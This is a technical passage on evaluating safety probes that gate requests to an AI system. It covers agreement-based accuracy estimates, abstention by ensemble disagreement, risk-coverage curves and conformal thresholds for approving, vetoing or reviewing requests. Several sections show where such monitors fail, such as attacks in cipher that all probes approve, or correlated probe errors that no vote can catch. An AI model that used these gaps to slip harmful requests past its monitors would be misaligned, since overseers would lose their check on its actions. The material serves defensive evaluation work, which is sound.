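The study closest to safety probes is by Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. They trained linear classifiers, or heads, on the frozen features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. They also fine-tuned small language models in full. In each set of models, they varied either the random starting weights of the head, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data each model saw. They then used agreement to estimate accuracy on shifted data. The table gives the average relative error of the estimates, so an estimate of 57% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as an error of 14%.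 (For the two question-answering columns, the estimate is of a score for overlap with the right answer.)

| What varies | CIFAR10C, heads on frozen CLIP | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence-pair classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

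CIFAR10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise. When only the order or subset of the data varied, pairs of heads agreed almost as often on damaged images as on clean ones, even though their accuracy fell. Agreement reliably fell along with accuracy only with random heads.

There were exceptions. For linear heads on the language model GPT-2 Medium, varying the data subset gave a slightly lower error than random heads (5.3% against 5.9%). When models generated their answers in free text, all three sources of variation worked.

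This seems to favour seed ensembles, but it also seems to conflict with the convexity argument, which implies that a penalised linear head's final weights don't depend on its starting weights. Even without a penalty, fully trained heads should give almost the same predictions from every seed, because CIFAR-10 has far more training images than CLIP features have dimensions.

The difference is how long the heads trained. Saxena and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.0005 for CIFAR-10 and stopped the heads at different times to spread their accuracies evenly. Many of the heads were therefore far from fully trained, and their random starting weights still influenced their predictions. Heads with the same starting weights had not had time to diverge, which would explain why changing the data order had so little effect.

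Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, build unfinished training into their theory. They treat a head as a mixture

w = c w* + s ε

where w* is the best possible classifier, ε is a random direction at right angles to it, and c² + s² = 1. As training proceeds, c grows from 0 to 1. When the data vary equally in all directions, the similarity between two heads (the cosine of the angle between them) is on average the product of their values of c. If w* is 97.7% accurate, two heads with c = 0.75 are each 93.3% accurate and have a similarity of about 0.56.

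Agreement tracks accuracy only if the similarity is within a certain range, which narrows and moves towards zero as the shift grows. Fully trained heads have c = 1 and a similarity of 1, so they agree on every input however far their accuracy falls.

The estimate therefore relies on randomness that further training would remove, at least for linear heads. A developer could keep some unfinished probes just to find the line, then apply it to the finished probe if that probe lies on the same line. This would not make a vote among finished probes any more informative.

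### Where the line breaks

If agreement on new data is not close to a straight-line function of agreement on familiar data, accuracy probably isn't either. Saxena and colleagues therefore trusted the method's estimates only when the line explained more than 95% of the variation in agreement (an R² above 0.95). For heads on CLIP, this rule excluded four of the 19 kinds of damage in CIFAR10C, and the estimates for the other 15 had an average error of 5.4%.

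Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, is the clearest case in which neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line. The R² for agreement was 0.59, but the estimates were off by only 6% to 10%, depending on the version of the method. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the R² was higher, at 0.85, but the estimates were off by 57% to 66%. A low R² is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't show how large the error will be.

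On most of the excluded shifts, a simpler method that uses each model's own confidence did better. It uses labelled familiar data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate, then counts how many new inputs fall below that threshold. On ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise, its error was 13%, compared with about 50% for the agreement method.

The 2025 theory may explain some of these failures. When a few directions account for most of the variation in the features, the similarity between two random heads varies widely from pair to pair, and so does their agreement. The features had this property under the six kinds of damage in CIFAR10C with the largest gap between the two fits. In this later experiment, accuracy under Gaussian noise still followed its line fairly well, with an R² of 0.93, but agreement followed its line less closely,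 with an R² of 0.78.

Baek and colleagues also address the more dangerous case, in which agreement follows a line but accuracy doesn't. They prove that when accuracy is far from its line, one of the three parts of agreement's departure from its own line must also be large, and they take this as a guarantee that agreement won't be falsely reassuring. However, the other two parts could in principle cancel the first, and the proof covers only linear classifiers on normally distributed data.

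Calibration also matters for this method. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared 19 image classifiers on damaged images and found that the straight-line patterns in agreement and accuracy disappeared as calibration error grew. Comparing the models' full probabilities instead of their top choices did not prevent this. Using the full probabilities improved the estimates on most shifts where the lines were strong, but top-choice agreement had the lowest median error across all kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images.

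### A correct average and a wrong approval

A developer could use these methods to monitor traffic. If estimated accuracy drops from one week to the next, the developer has good reason to label some recent requests or send more of them for review. Deciding whether to approve a particular request is different because it depends on which requests the probes get wrong, and a batch estimate gives only the total number of errors.

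In an invented batch of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Two probes disagree on 100 benign requests, and each wrongly flags 50 of those. Both probes also approve the same 50 harmful requests. Each probe therefore makes 100 errors, an error rate of 1%. The disagreement rate is also 1%, so using it to estimate accuracy gives the correct figure of 99%. But both probes miss half of the harmful requests. If the gate sent every disputed request to a reviewer, the reviewer would correct all the false flags but catch none of the missed harmful requests, because the probes agree on those.

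Estimating the missed-harm rate this way would require a batch of only harmful requests, and selecting them requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, probes that approve everything always agree and are 99.99% accurate, even though they miss every harmful request.

Even with perfect calibration, the disagreement on one input can differ from the chance of an error on it. When 20% of seeds vote "harmful", two seeds disagree with probability 32%. If the request is benign, this overstates the risk, because a random seed is wrong with probability 20%. The error probability rises to 80% if the request is harmful, so disagreement understates the risk by more than half. The average error rate over many requests with the same votes is 32%, but the gate has to decide on each request without knowing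 whether it is benign or harmful.

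## Is disagreement a better reason to abstain than a single probe's score?

Disagreement alone is probably not a better reason to abstain than a single probe's score. A gate should abstain where it is likely to be wrong, and five probes can agree when they are all wrong or all unsure. In a seed ensemble trained to identify molecules, disagreement usually predicted errors less well than ordinary confidence did. In a study of eye disease, disagreement seemed better at preventing missed cases, but much of that advantage came from how the study counted missed cases. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for safety probes.

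### A risk curve from ten requests

Selective coverage is the share of inputs on which a gate does not abstain. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions for character recognition in 1957. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a general theory of the trade-off in 2010, using a curve that plots risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the theory to deep networks in 2017.

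In the invented example below, a probe vetoes requests that score 0.5 or above and approves the rest. Its confidence is the distance between the score and 0.5, and the table lists the most confident verdicts first. Each row gives the risk if the probe decides that request and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Score | Verdict | True label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
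| 0.02 | approve | benign | 10% | 0% |
| 0.04 | approve | harmful | 20% | 50% |
| 0.95 | veto | harmful | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.07 | approve | benign | 40% | 25% |
| 0.10 | approve | benign | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | veto | harmful | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.15 | approve | benign | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.30 | approve | benign | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.65 | veto | benign | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.45 | approve | harmful | 100% | 30% |

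Abstaining on the two least confident requests cuts the risk from 30% to 12.5%. Abstaining on more raises the risk again, because one of the errors is the second most confident verdict.

Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which for N inputs is the average of the N risks:

AURC = (1/N) Σ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident verdicts. Here it is 0.224, and lower is better. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out, this is the risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

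### The operating point

Developers choose the coverage deliberately. The Gemini cascade sent 8% of requests to the LLM, so the probe's coverage was 92%. Most of the area under its curve would come from gates that abstain far more often.

The difference matters in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which compares reasons to abstain for one image classifier. The classifier was 92.9% accurate on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One reason was the entropy of its output. Another was feature distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation is from the average for its predicted class. The spread of unpenalised linear probes is also a kind of distance from the training data, so feature distance is a rough stand-in for it. A third score combined entropy, the highest class probability and feature distance in a logistic regression.

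| Score | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.0086 | 8 | 281 |
| Feature distance | 0.0185 | 48 | 461 |
| Combination | 0.0136 | 34 | 286 |

The combination's area is almost 60% larger than entropy's. A system that decided only half the images would make four times as many errors using the combination as using entropy, but if it decided 90% of them, the difference would be five errors in 9,000 images.

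Gogulapati also set thresholds that guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. When 1,000 labelled images were used to set the threshold, the classifier could decide 84.8% of the test images with entropy, 80.6% with the combination and 62.0% with distance. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on distance or the combination could guarantee that error rate. The experiment used one training run. All its images were familiar, which is the least favourable setting for a score meant to detect unfamiliar ones.

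### Confident errors

An error counts toward the risk at its own position in the ranking and at every later one. Early errors therefore add more to the area than later ones, especially since the early risks have small denominators. In the table of ten requests, the error in second place contributes (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.193 to the area, or 86% of the total, while the error in last place contributes 0.01.

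*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that this weighting can favour the worse of two systems. On CIFAR-10, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors last, yet it had a worse AURC. The more accurate method made a few of its 446 errors with very high confidence, on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

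Traub and colleagues fix this by dividing the number of errors by the total number of inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The error in second place then counts nine times as much as the one in last place, instead of 19 times. When they re-ranked 13 confidence scores this way, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

It may well make sense to weight confident misses heavily when evaluating a safety gate, since abstaining on doubtful requests will never catch them. But AURC gives the same weight to a confident false veto or a wrong label in the test set. The repaired area is less erratic, but it still averages over coverages that the gate will never use.

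### Missed harm in a pooled curve

At 80% coverage, the gate in the table of ten requests has a selective risk of 12.5%. It decides three harmful requests and approves one of them, a miss rate of one third. This miss rate isn't visible in the selective risk, which pools the harmful requests with a larger number of benign ones.

With realistic traffic, the curve can rank two gates in the wrong order. Suppose each gate decides 9,000 requests, ten of them harmful. One approves all ten and makes no other errors, for a selective risk of 0.11%. The other blocks all ten but also blocks 20 benign requests, so its selective risk is 0.22% and it ranks below the gate that missed every attack.

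Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar conflict in grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They treated the severe grades, 22% of the test images, as critical because those patients need treatment. Abstaining when the highest class probability was low gave the smallest area under the curve for all errors, 0.126. It did badly on a second curve, which plots the share of decided critical cases that the system graded as safe. The table gives areas under this second curve. Two networks each made 30 varied predictions per image, one by sampling its weights from an approximate Bayesian distribution and the other by switching off random units (dropout).

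| Reason to abstain | Bayesian network | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Low highest probability | 0.639 | 0.268 |
| High entropy of the mean prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 |
| High mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 |

Disagreement, measured by mutual information, clearly beat entropy with the Bayesian network but clearly lost to it with dropout. How the varied predictions were produced therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. Toure and Stephens also trained five networks from different seeds, starting from a shared pretrained network. This version is the closest to a seed ensemble, but they reported only mutual information for it (0.354), not entropy.

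Even with the Bayesian network, mutual information has only a small advantage over entropy when misses are counted as a share of all critical cases. At 80% coverage, the system missed 40.1% of the critical cases it decided when it used entropy, and 33.9% when it used mutual information. But it also sent more critical cases to a doctor when it used entropy (42.1% of them, compared with 33.4%). As a share of all critical cases, it therefore missed about 23.2% with entropy and 22.6% with mutual information. A safety gate should be judged by this overall rate, because a harmful request sent to review hasn't got through.

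Variance has another problem with rare classes. It cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean score, so its limit is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but 0.0099 at a mean of 0.01. A gate that reviews the requests with the highest variance will therefore seldom review those with very low mean scores, which include its confident misses. To compensate, Toure and Stephens divided the variance by twice the mean. For the critical grades, this reduced the area to 0.285 with the Bayesian network, but only to 0.419 with dropout.

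Another repair gives each error its own cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, score a language model +1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and −2 for refusing a question it could have answered. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)L ≥ −2, which means

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L)

A penalty of 10 requires 73% confidence, and a penalty of 100 requires 97%. Three models each answered 60% to 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their scores on the resulting scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, partly because they differed in when they refused. Lei and colleagues based their penalties on the judgements of other language models. A gate's developer would have to decide how many false vetoes are as bad as one missed attack, and that decision could change how the gates rank.

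### Better answers or better abstention

An ensemble can have a better curve than a single probe simply because it makes fewer errors. If a probe is wrong 10% of the time, an ensemble is wrong 8% of the time, and both abstain at random, their expected areas under the curve are 0.10 and 0.08, even though neither is more likely to abstain when it is wrong.

A normalised area removes most of this effect. Like the prediction-rejection ratio for correctness probes, it compares the area with those for perfect and random orders, but the scale is reversed, so a perfect order scores 0 and a random one 1. For the ten requests, a perfect order would put the three errors last, for an AURC of 0.065, and a random order would average 0.3. The probe's normalised area is therefore (0.224 − 0.065)/(0.3 − 0.065) = 0.68. (The normalised area still gives confident errors the excessive weight that Traub and colleagues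 criticise.)

In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) used it to test a seed ensemble directly. Five networks with different starting weights and data orders identified molecules from their mass spectra by ranking candidates from a database. A prediction counted as correct if the right molecule was among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates.

| Reason to abstain | First 1 | First 5 | First 20 |
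|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |
| High entropy of the mean prediction | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| High average entropy of the members | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.407 |
| High mutual information | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| Far from the training data | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.929 |

Disagreement alone was worse than entropy in every column, and worse than simple confidence in two of the three. Adding it to the members' average entropy gives the entropy of the mean, which did best, so disagreement did contain some information. Distance from the training data was almost useless. This is a more demanding test than Gogulapati's because the dataset doesn't split structurally similar molecules between the training and test sets. The task was also much harder than most safety classification, with the right molecule ranked first only 13% of the time.

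### Disagreement is only part of the risk

The result for molecules is what theory predicts. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the expected error on an input into two parts:

T = A + E

A predictor's total expected error on an input, T, is the sum of two parts, A and E. A is the error that even the best predictor would make because the input is ambiguous. E is the regret, the extra error from not knowing the best predictor. Chow's rule achieves the lowest selective risk by abstaining when T is high. Disagreement among ensemble members estimates only E, and it does so well only if the members are a faithful sample of the predictors that fit the data. Networks trained from different seeds are not a faithful sample.

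A matters for requests like the one about an unnamed login page. If defenders and attackers send that request equally often, five perfect probes would agree on a score of 0.5, but a forced verdict would still be wrong half the time.

There is still a case for giving disagreement extra weight. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a system must limit both its error rate and its regret, the best score to threshold is

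(1 − λ)A + λE

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this ranks inputs by total risk, and at λ = 1 by regret alone. A larger λ could make sense for a gate if the reviewer sees only the same ambiguous words as the probe. Sending the login request to a stronger classifier would then waste its time, whereas a request in an unfamiliar cipher might benefit. If the reviewer can ask who owns the page, ambiguity is a good reason to abstain too.

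### Familiar test data

A curve computed only on familiar data can't show whether a gate will abstain on new kinds of attack. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes computing the area under the curve on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with separate thresholds for confidence and for unfamiliarity. The measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so a developer who has to fix the thresholds in advance should expect worse performance. The result also depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the tester adds.

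It isn't clear that disagreement would do well on such a mixture. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) found mutual information the best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while Xia and Bouganis had found it worse than a single network's entropy.

### A fair test for a gate

A developer could settle the question for a particular gate with an experiment on labelled data. It should hold out a whole type of harm, such as attacks on industrial equipment, because a random split puts close relatives of the test attacks into the training data. It should then compare three reasons to abstain: one probe's score, the mean score of five probes, and the spread of the five. (With the spread, the mean still decides between approval and veto when the gate doesn't abstain.)

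Each rule can be given two thresholds, set on separate data, so that every rule sends the same share of benign requests to review and the gate vetoes the same share. Since nearly all traffic is benign, this also equalises the abstention rate. The rules then differ only in how they treat harmful requests. The table shows an invented result for 500 harmful requests of the held-out type, with every rule sending 5% of benign requests to review and vetoing 0.5%.

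| Reason to abstain (invented data) | Approved | Reviewed | Vetoed | Approved with five "benign" votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe's score near the cut-off | 150 | 90 | 260 | – |
| Mean score near the cut-off | 135 | 95 | 270 | 125 |
| High spread | 160 | 60 | 280 | 155 |

In this example, the ensemble helps through its mean score, which lowers the missed-harm rate from 30% to 27%. Using the spread raises it to 32%. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that the ensemble is useless, and readers who compare only the first two might credit its measure of uncertainty for a gain that came from averaging. The last column counts the misses on which all members agreed, which no vote-counting rule can catch, whatever threshold the developer sets.

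A difference of 15 requests could be due to chance, because each missed-harm rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. The developer should therefore look at which requests the rules treat differently, and repeat the test with new sets of seeds and other held-out types of harm.

The spread might still add information that the mean lacks. To test this, the developer can take requests with nearly the same mean score, say between 0.05 and 0.06, and split them into halves with lower and higher spread. If 1% of the lower half and 3% of the higher half are harmful, the spread adds information. If both figures are 2%, it adds none in that range. The range has to be narrow because the limit on the variance rises with the mean, so in a wide range the high-spread half would just have higher scores. Abe and colleagues made a similar comparison for image classifiers, but they looked at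 whether the images were unfamiliar, not whether the verdicts were wrong.

If the spread passes this check, the table should have a separate row for a combined rule. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) proposes one that compares the margin between the two leading classes with the members' spread, so a narrow lead counts for less when the members disagree.

### Ten identical wrong answers

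Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between agreement and a score trained on labels, using language models that answer questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports their tests of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, one on general knowledge and two on medicine or biology. To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups (semantic entropy). This entropy is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing. The score came from a linear probe that uses the model's activations before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be correct.

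The table gives the results for general knowledge, as the area in excess of a perfect order. Lower is better.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.073 |

Qwen gave many answers with zero entropy, and some of them were wrong. Agreement could not separate the wrong answers from the correct ones, but the probe scored these answers differently and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

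Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. That holds for two entropy measures that take less compute, where the combination had a smaller excess area in 20 of 24 cases. The results are mixed for semantic entropy itself, where the combination had a smaller area in seven of the 12 pairings of model and question set. When the researchers set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, the combination came closer to the targets in only five pairings. Each test set had 150 questions, so many of these differences may be noise.

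Semantic entropy compares repeated answers from one model, not probes from different seeds, but it also misses errors that the answers share. On biomedical questions, Ministral could reach a 15% error rate by abstaining when entropy was high only if it refused nearly every question, because some of its wrong answers had among the lowest entropy. With the correctness probe added, it could reach that rate while still answering a useful share of the questions.

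## What does a conformal abstention guarantee promise?

A conformal guarantee limits how often a gate makes a particular kind of error, on average, on new requests drawn from the same source as its calibration examples. For example, it can limit the gate to approving at most 5% of harmful requests. The guarantee holds whether the gate uses one probe, a seed ensemble or a random number, because a worse score only makes the gate abstain more often. But it doesn't limit the chance of error on any particular request, and a gate that meets the guarantee can still miss every attack of a rare type.

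### A threshold from ranks

Suppose a developer keeps 99 harmful requests out of training as a calibration set and scores each one with the finished probe. If a new harmful request is exchangeable with those 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. That happens exactly when it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. A gate that approves only requests below that score therefore has a 5% chance of approving the new harmful request.

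For n harmful calibration examples and a limit of α, the approval threshold is the k-th lowest harmful score, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

A new harmful request scores below this threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Tied scores can only lower the probability. This bound does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the probe is. The method is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data for training and calibration.

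With 19 harmful examples and a limit of 1%, k is 0.2, which rounds down to zero, so there is no valid threshold and the gate can't approve anything. A new harmful request has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all 19 examples, so even the strictest threshold would miss 5% of harmful requests. A 1% limit requires at least 99 harmful examples, and with exactly 99, the gate may approve only requests that score below all of them.

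The veto threshold comes from benign examples in the same way, counting down from the highest score. With 999 benign examples and a limit of 1%, the gate vetoes only requests that score above the tenth-highest benign example.

### From prediction sets to actions

Conformal methods usually produce a prediction set, which contains every label the calibration data do not rule out. For this gate, a score below the approval threshold rules out "harmful", and a score above the veto threshold rules out "benign".

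| Labels left in the set | Action |
|---|---|
| Benign only | approve |
| Harmful only | veto |
| Both | abstain |
| Neither | abstain |

For example, the gate might approve below 0.12, veto above 0.70 and abstain in between, where both labels remain possible. This resembles the Gemini cascade, but each threshold now comes with a limit on one type of error.

The set can be empty only if the probe separates the classes so well that the approval threshold is higher than the veto threshold. With an approval threshold of 0.60 and a veto threshold of 0.40, a score of 0.50 is unusually low for a harmful request and unusually high for a benign one. The gate can always abstain here, because abstaining can only reduce the two error rates. The developer could also use any single cut-off between 0.40 and 0.60, which would let the gate decide every request and stay within both limits.

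### Four promises

A 5% limit can apply to four different groups of requests. Basic split conformal prediction calibrates on harmful and benign examples together, and guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct label for at least 95% of all requests. This guarantee is nearly worthless when harm is rare, because a gate could meet it while approving every attack.

Calibrating each class separately, as above, limits both the missed-harm rate and the false-veto rate whatever the prevalence. But the limit on missed harm applies to the average over all harmful requests. If 4% of them are attacks written in cipher, the gate can approve every one of these attacks and still meet the 5% limit. A developer who knows about ciphers in advance and has enough labelled examples can calibrate on cipher attacks separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber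 and Bates, 2024) proves that this works for any fixed division of the data into groups, including groups defined by both the input and its label.

A safety team would most like a guarantee that limits the error rate for each individual request. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no useful method can give this guarantee without further assumptions if inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a real chance of recurring. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to include each label at least 95% of the time for every input. For any given request, the gate could then rule out "harmful" at most 5% of the time and "benign" at most 5% of the time, so it would abstain on even the most obvious request at least 90% of the time.

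Calibration can't turn agreement among five probes into a guarantee about a single request, because no finite calibration set can rule out that the request is an exception to the pattern around it. Assuming that similar activations have similar chances of harm would help, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. The agreement may still be good evidence about the request.

The fourth promise is a limit on errors among the requests that the gate decides. This invented example has 10,000 requests, with limits of 5% on missed harm and 1% on false vetoes:

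| | Approved | Abstained | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 5 | 58 | 37 |
| 9,900 benign requests | 6,300 | 3,501 | 99 |

The gate meets both within-class limits exactly. Yet it approves 12% of the harmful requests it decides (5 of 42), and 73% of its vetoes are wrong (99 of 136). Its overall selective risk is 1.6%. The share of wrong vetoes and the selective risk also depend on how common harmful requests are, so the developer can't calculate them from the within-class limits alone.

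### One gate and the average gate

The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, but a developer draws only one. If the 99 harmful examples in that set happen to score unusually high, the approval threshold will be too high.

We can calculate the likely size of the error by first replacing each harmful score with its percentile among all harmful requests. If the examples are independent draws without ties, the 99 percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gate's true missed-harm rate is the fifth-lowest of these percentiles, which follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Vovk introduced this result in 2012, according to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026).

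Across gates, the true missed-harm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The middle 90% of gates have rates between 2.0% and 9.0%. About 44% of gates miss more than 5% of harmful requests, and 2.5% miss more than 10%. With 999 harmful examples and the fiftieth-lowest score as the threshold, the middle 90% of gates have rates between about 3.9% and 6.2%.

A stricter threshold can make the guarantee apply to the one gate the developer deploys. If the gate approves only below the second-lowest of the 99 harmful scores, there is only a 3.9% chance that its true missed-harm rate exceeds 5%. However, the missed-harm rate then averages 2%, well below the limit, so the gate abstains on many benign requests it could have approved.

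Testing on new data adds further random variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the number of errors in a finite batch follows a beta-binomial distribution. For gates calibrated on 99 harmful examples and tested on 100 more, the number missed averages five with a standard deviation of 3.1, so missing eight would not be a sign that the method had failed.

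### What a better score buys

Angelopoulos and colleagues' coverage theorem holds for any score that the developer fixes before calibration. The table compares three scores under the same limits of 5% and 1%. The comparison assumes large calibration sets and normally distributed scores with equal variance in each class.

| Score | Harmful approved | Benign vetoed | Benign sent to review | Harmful vetoed |
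|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number (ROC-AUC 0.50) | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Fair probe (ROC-AUC 0.92) | 5% | 1% | 35% | 37% |
| Good probe (ROC-AUC 0.98) | 5% | 1% | 8% | 75% |

With the random number as the score, both guarantees hold, but the gate sends almost everything to review. The developer could instead base the score on a seed ensemble, for example by taking the mean of five probes. Adding a multiple of their spread to the mean would make requests they disagree on harder to approve. If the ensemble is informative, the gate will abstain less often at the same limits. If all five probes make the same mistakes, calibration will lower the approval threshold to account for those that occur in the harmful examples.

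Vote counts are a poor score for setting this threshold. In the earlier example, five probes each miss 10% of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.9, and all five miss the same 8.2%. Among 99 harmful examples, about eight would then have no votes for "harmful". Under a 5% limit, the gate approves only requests with fewer votes than the fifth-lowest count among those examples. That count is zero, so the gate can't approve even a unanimous "benign" verdict. The mean score might still yield a usable threshold, because it can distinguish between requests with the same number of votes.

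Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, ran into the same problem with email filters. They asked GPT-4o how suspicious each email was and calibrated the answers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a limit of 1% on false alarms. The model gave only ten different scores, and the filter caught 56.4% of phishing and spam. They then added randomness to the model's answers and compared a single run with the average of three:

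| Score | Different values | False alarms | Phishing and spam caught | False alarms with an ordinary tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 33 | 0.49% | 28.5% | 3.55% |
| Average of three runs | 105 | 0.51% | 73.2% | 1.94% |

Calibration kept the false-alarm rate within its limit both with and without averaging. Averaging hardly changed that rate, but it let the filter catch more than twice as much. Ordinary thresholds tuned on validation data exceeded the limit in both cases. The three runs differed in how the model sampled its answer, not in its training, so averaging probes trained from different seeds might help less.

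Breaking ties at random is another way to deal with coarse scores. It raised the share caught with GPT-4o's original ten scores from 56.4% to 80.0%. But 7.0% of the decisions then differed between random draws, which is awkward when the filter's decisions have to be explained to analysts.

Bista and colleagues also used one calibration set for several levels of action. Each email gets a p-value:

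p = (1 + number of legitimate examples with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

The filter clears emails with a p-value above 0.10. It sends the rest to an analyst, sends them to a specialist or blocks them, depending on how low the p-value is. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, at most 1% go to a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. The calibration set contains only legitimate emails, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much phishing gets through.

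The score has to stay fixed after calibration. If a developer trains 100 seeds and picks the one that does best on the calibration set, the calibration examples have influenced the score and the new request has not, so the examples and the request are no longer exchangeable. The developer therefore needs to choose seeds using separate data, and to calibrate again after replacing a member of the ensemble.

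A developer could also use agreement to define a group, by calibrating only on harmful requests that all five probes call benign and promising to approve at most 5% of those. With a correlation of 0.9, collecting the 19 examples needed would take about 230 labelled harmful requests. If the gate approved only requests that all five probes call benign, it would then miss about 0.4% of all harmful requests. However, the harmful requests in this group fool all five probes, so their mean scores are probably as low as those of ordinary benign requests. The gate might have to send most benign traffic to review unless it had another source of information.

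### Limiting average loss

Conformal risk control extends the argument from counting errors to averaging losses. The developer assigns each possible error a loss between 0 and 1, and the total must never fall as the gate approves more. With n calibration examples, the method picks the most permissive threshold at which

average calibration loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

For 99 harmful examples and a limit of 5%, this allows a total calibration loss of 4, because the new request could add at most 1, for a total of 5 out of 100. If every missed attack has a loss of 1, the gate may approve up to four calibration attacks, which gives the same threshold as before. If the developer gives less serious attacks a loss of 0.2, the gate could approve 20 of those instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on a new request is then at most α, again averaged over calibration sets.

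This theorem doesn't cover selective risk, which can rise or fall as the gate decides more requests, as the earlier table of ten requests showed. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore claim control only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows. In their experiments with a 15% limit on selective risk, language models answered 46.2% of one set of questions and got 14.3% of those answers wrong. On another set, they answered 58.7% and got 13.8% of those answers wrong.

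Choosing the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 5% and a probe's true error rate is 6% at every threshold, because its confidence is unrelated to whether it is correct. The most confident verdict in the calibration set is correct 94% of the time, and when it is, a threshold that accepts only that verdict has an observed error rate of zero. The search therefore finds a passing threshold in at least 94% of calibration sets, even though the true error rate is above the limit at every threshold.

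In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found an exact counterexample to a published method that adds a small correction to this kind of search. Their own method starts from a threshold that is safe by a known margin and loosens it only as far as the margin allows. In their experiments, language models answered more questions with this method than with the starting threshold, though the method could do little when the margin was small.

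### Testing each threshold

Learn-then-test limits, with high probability, the selective risk of the specific gate that the developer deploys. The developer lists K candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results. For each threshold, the developer uses the observed errors to calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound, a binomial upper bound on the true error rate. If the true error rate were equal to this bound, the probability of seeing so few errors would be only δ. The developer can then use the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit.

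For example, suppose a gate decides 200 calibration requests and makes two errors. The observed error rate is 1%, but with δ = 5% the upper bound is 3.1%. If the developer is choosing among ten thresholds, each bound is computed with δ = 0.5%, and the upper bound rises to 4.6%. This is still below a 5% limit on the error rate, so the gate may use the threshold. The chance that any of the ten bounds is too low is at most 5%, however the developer chooses among them.

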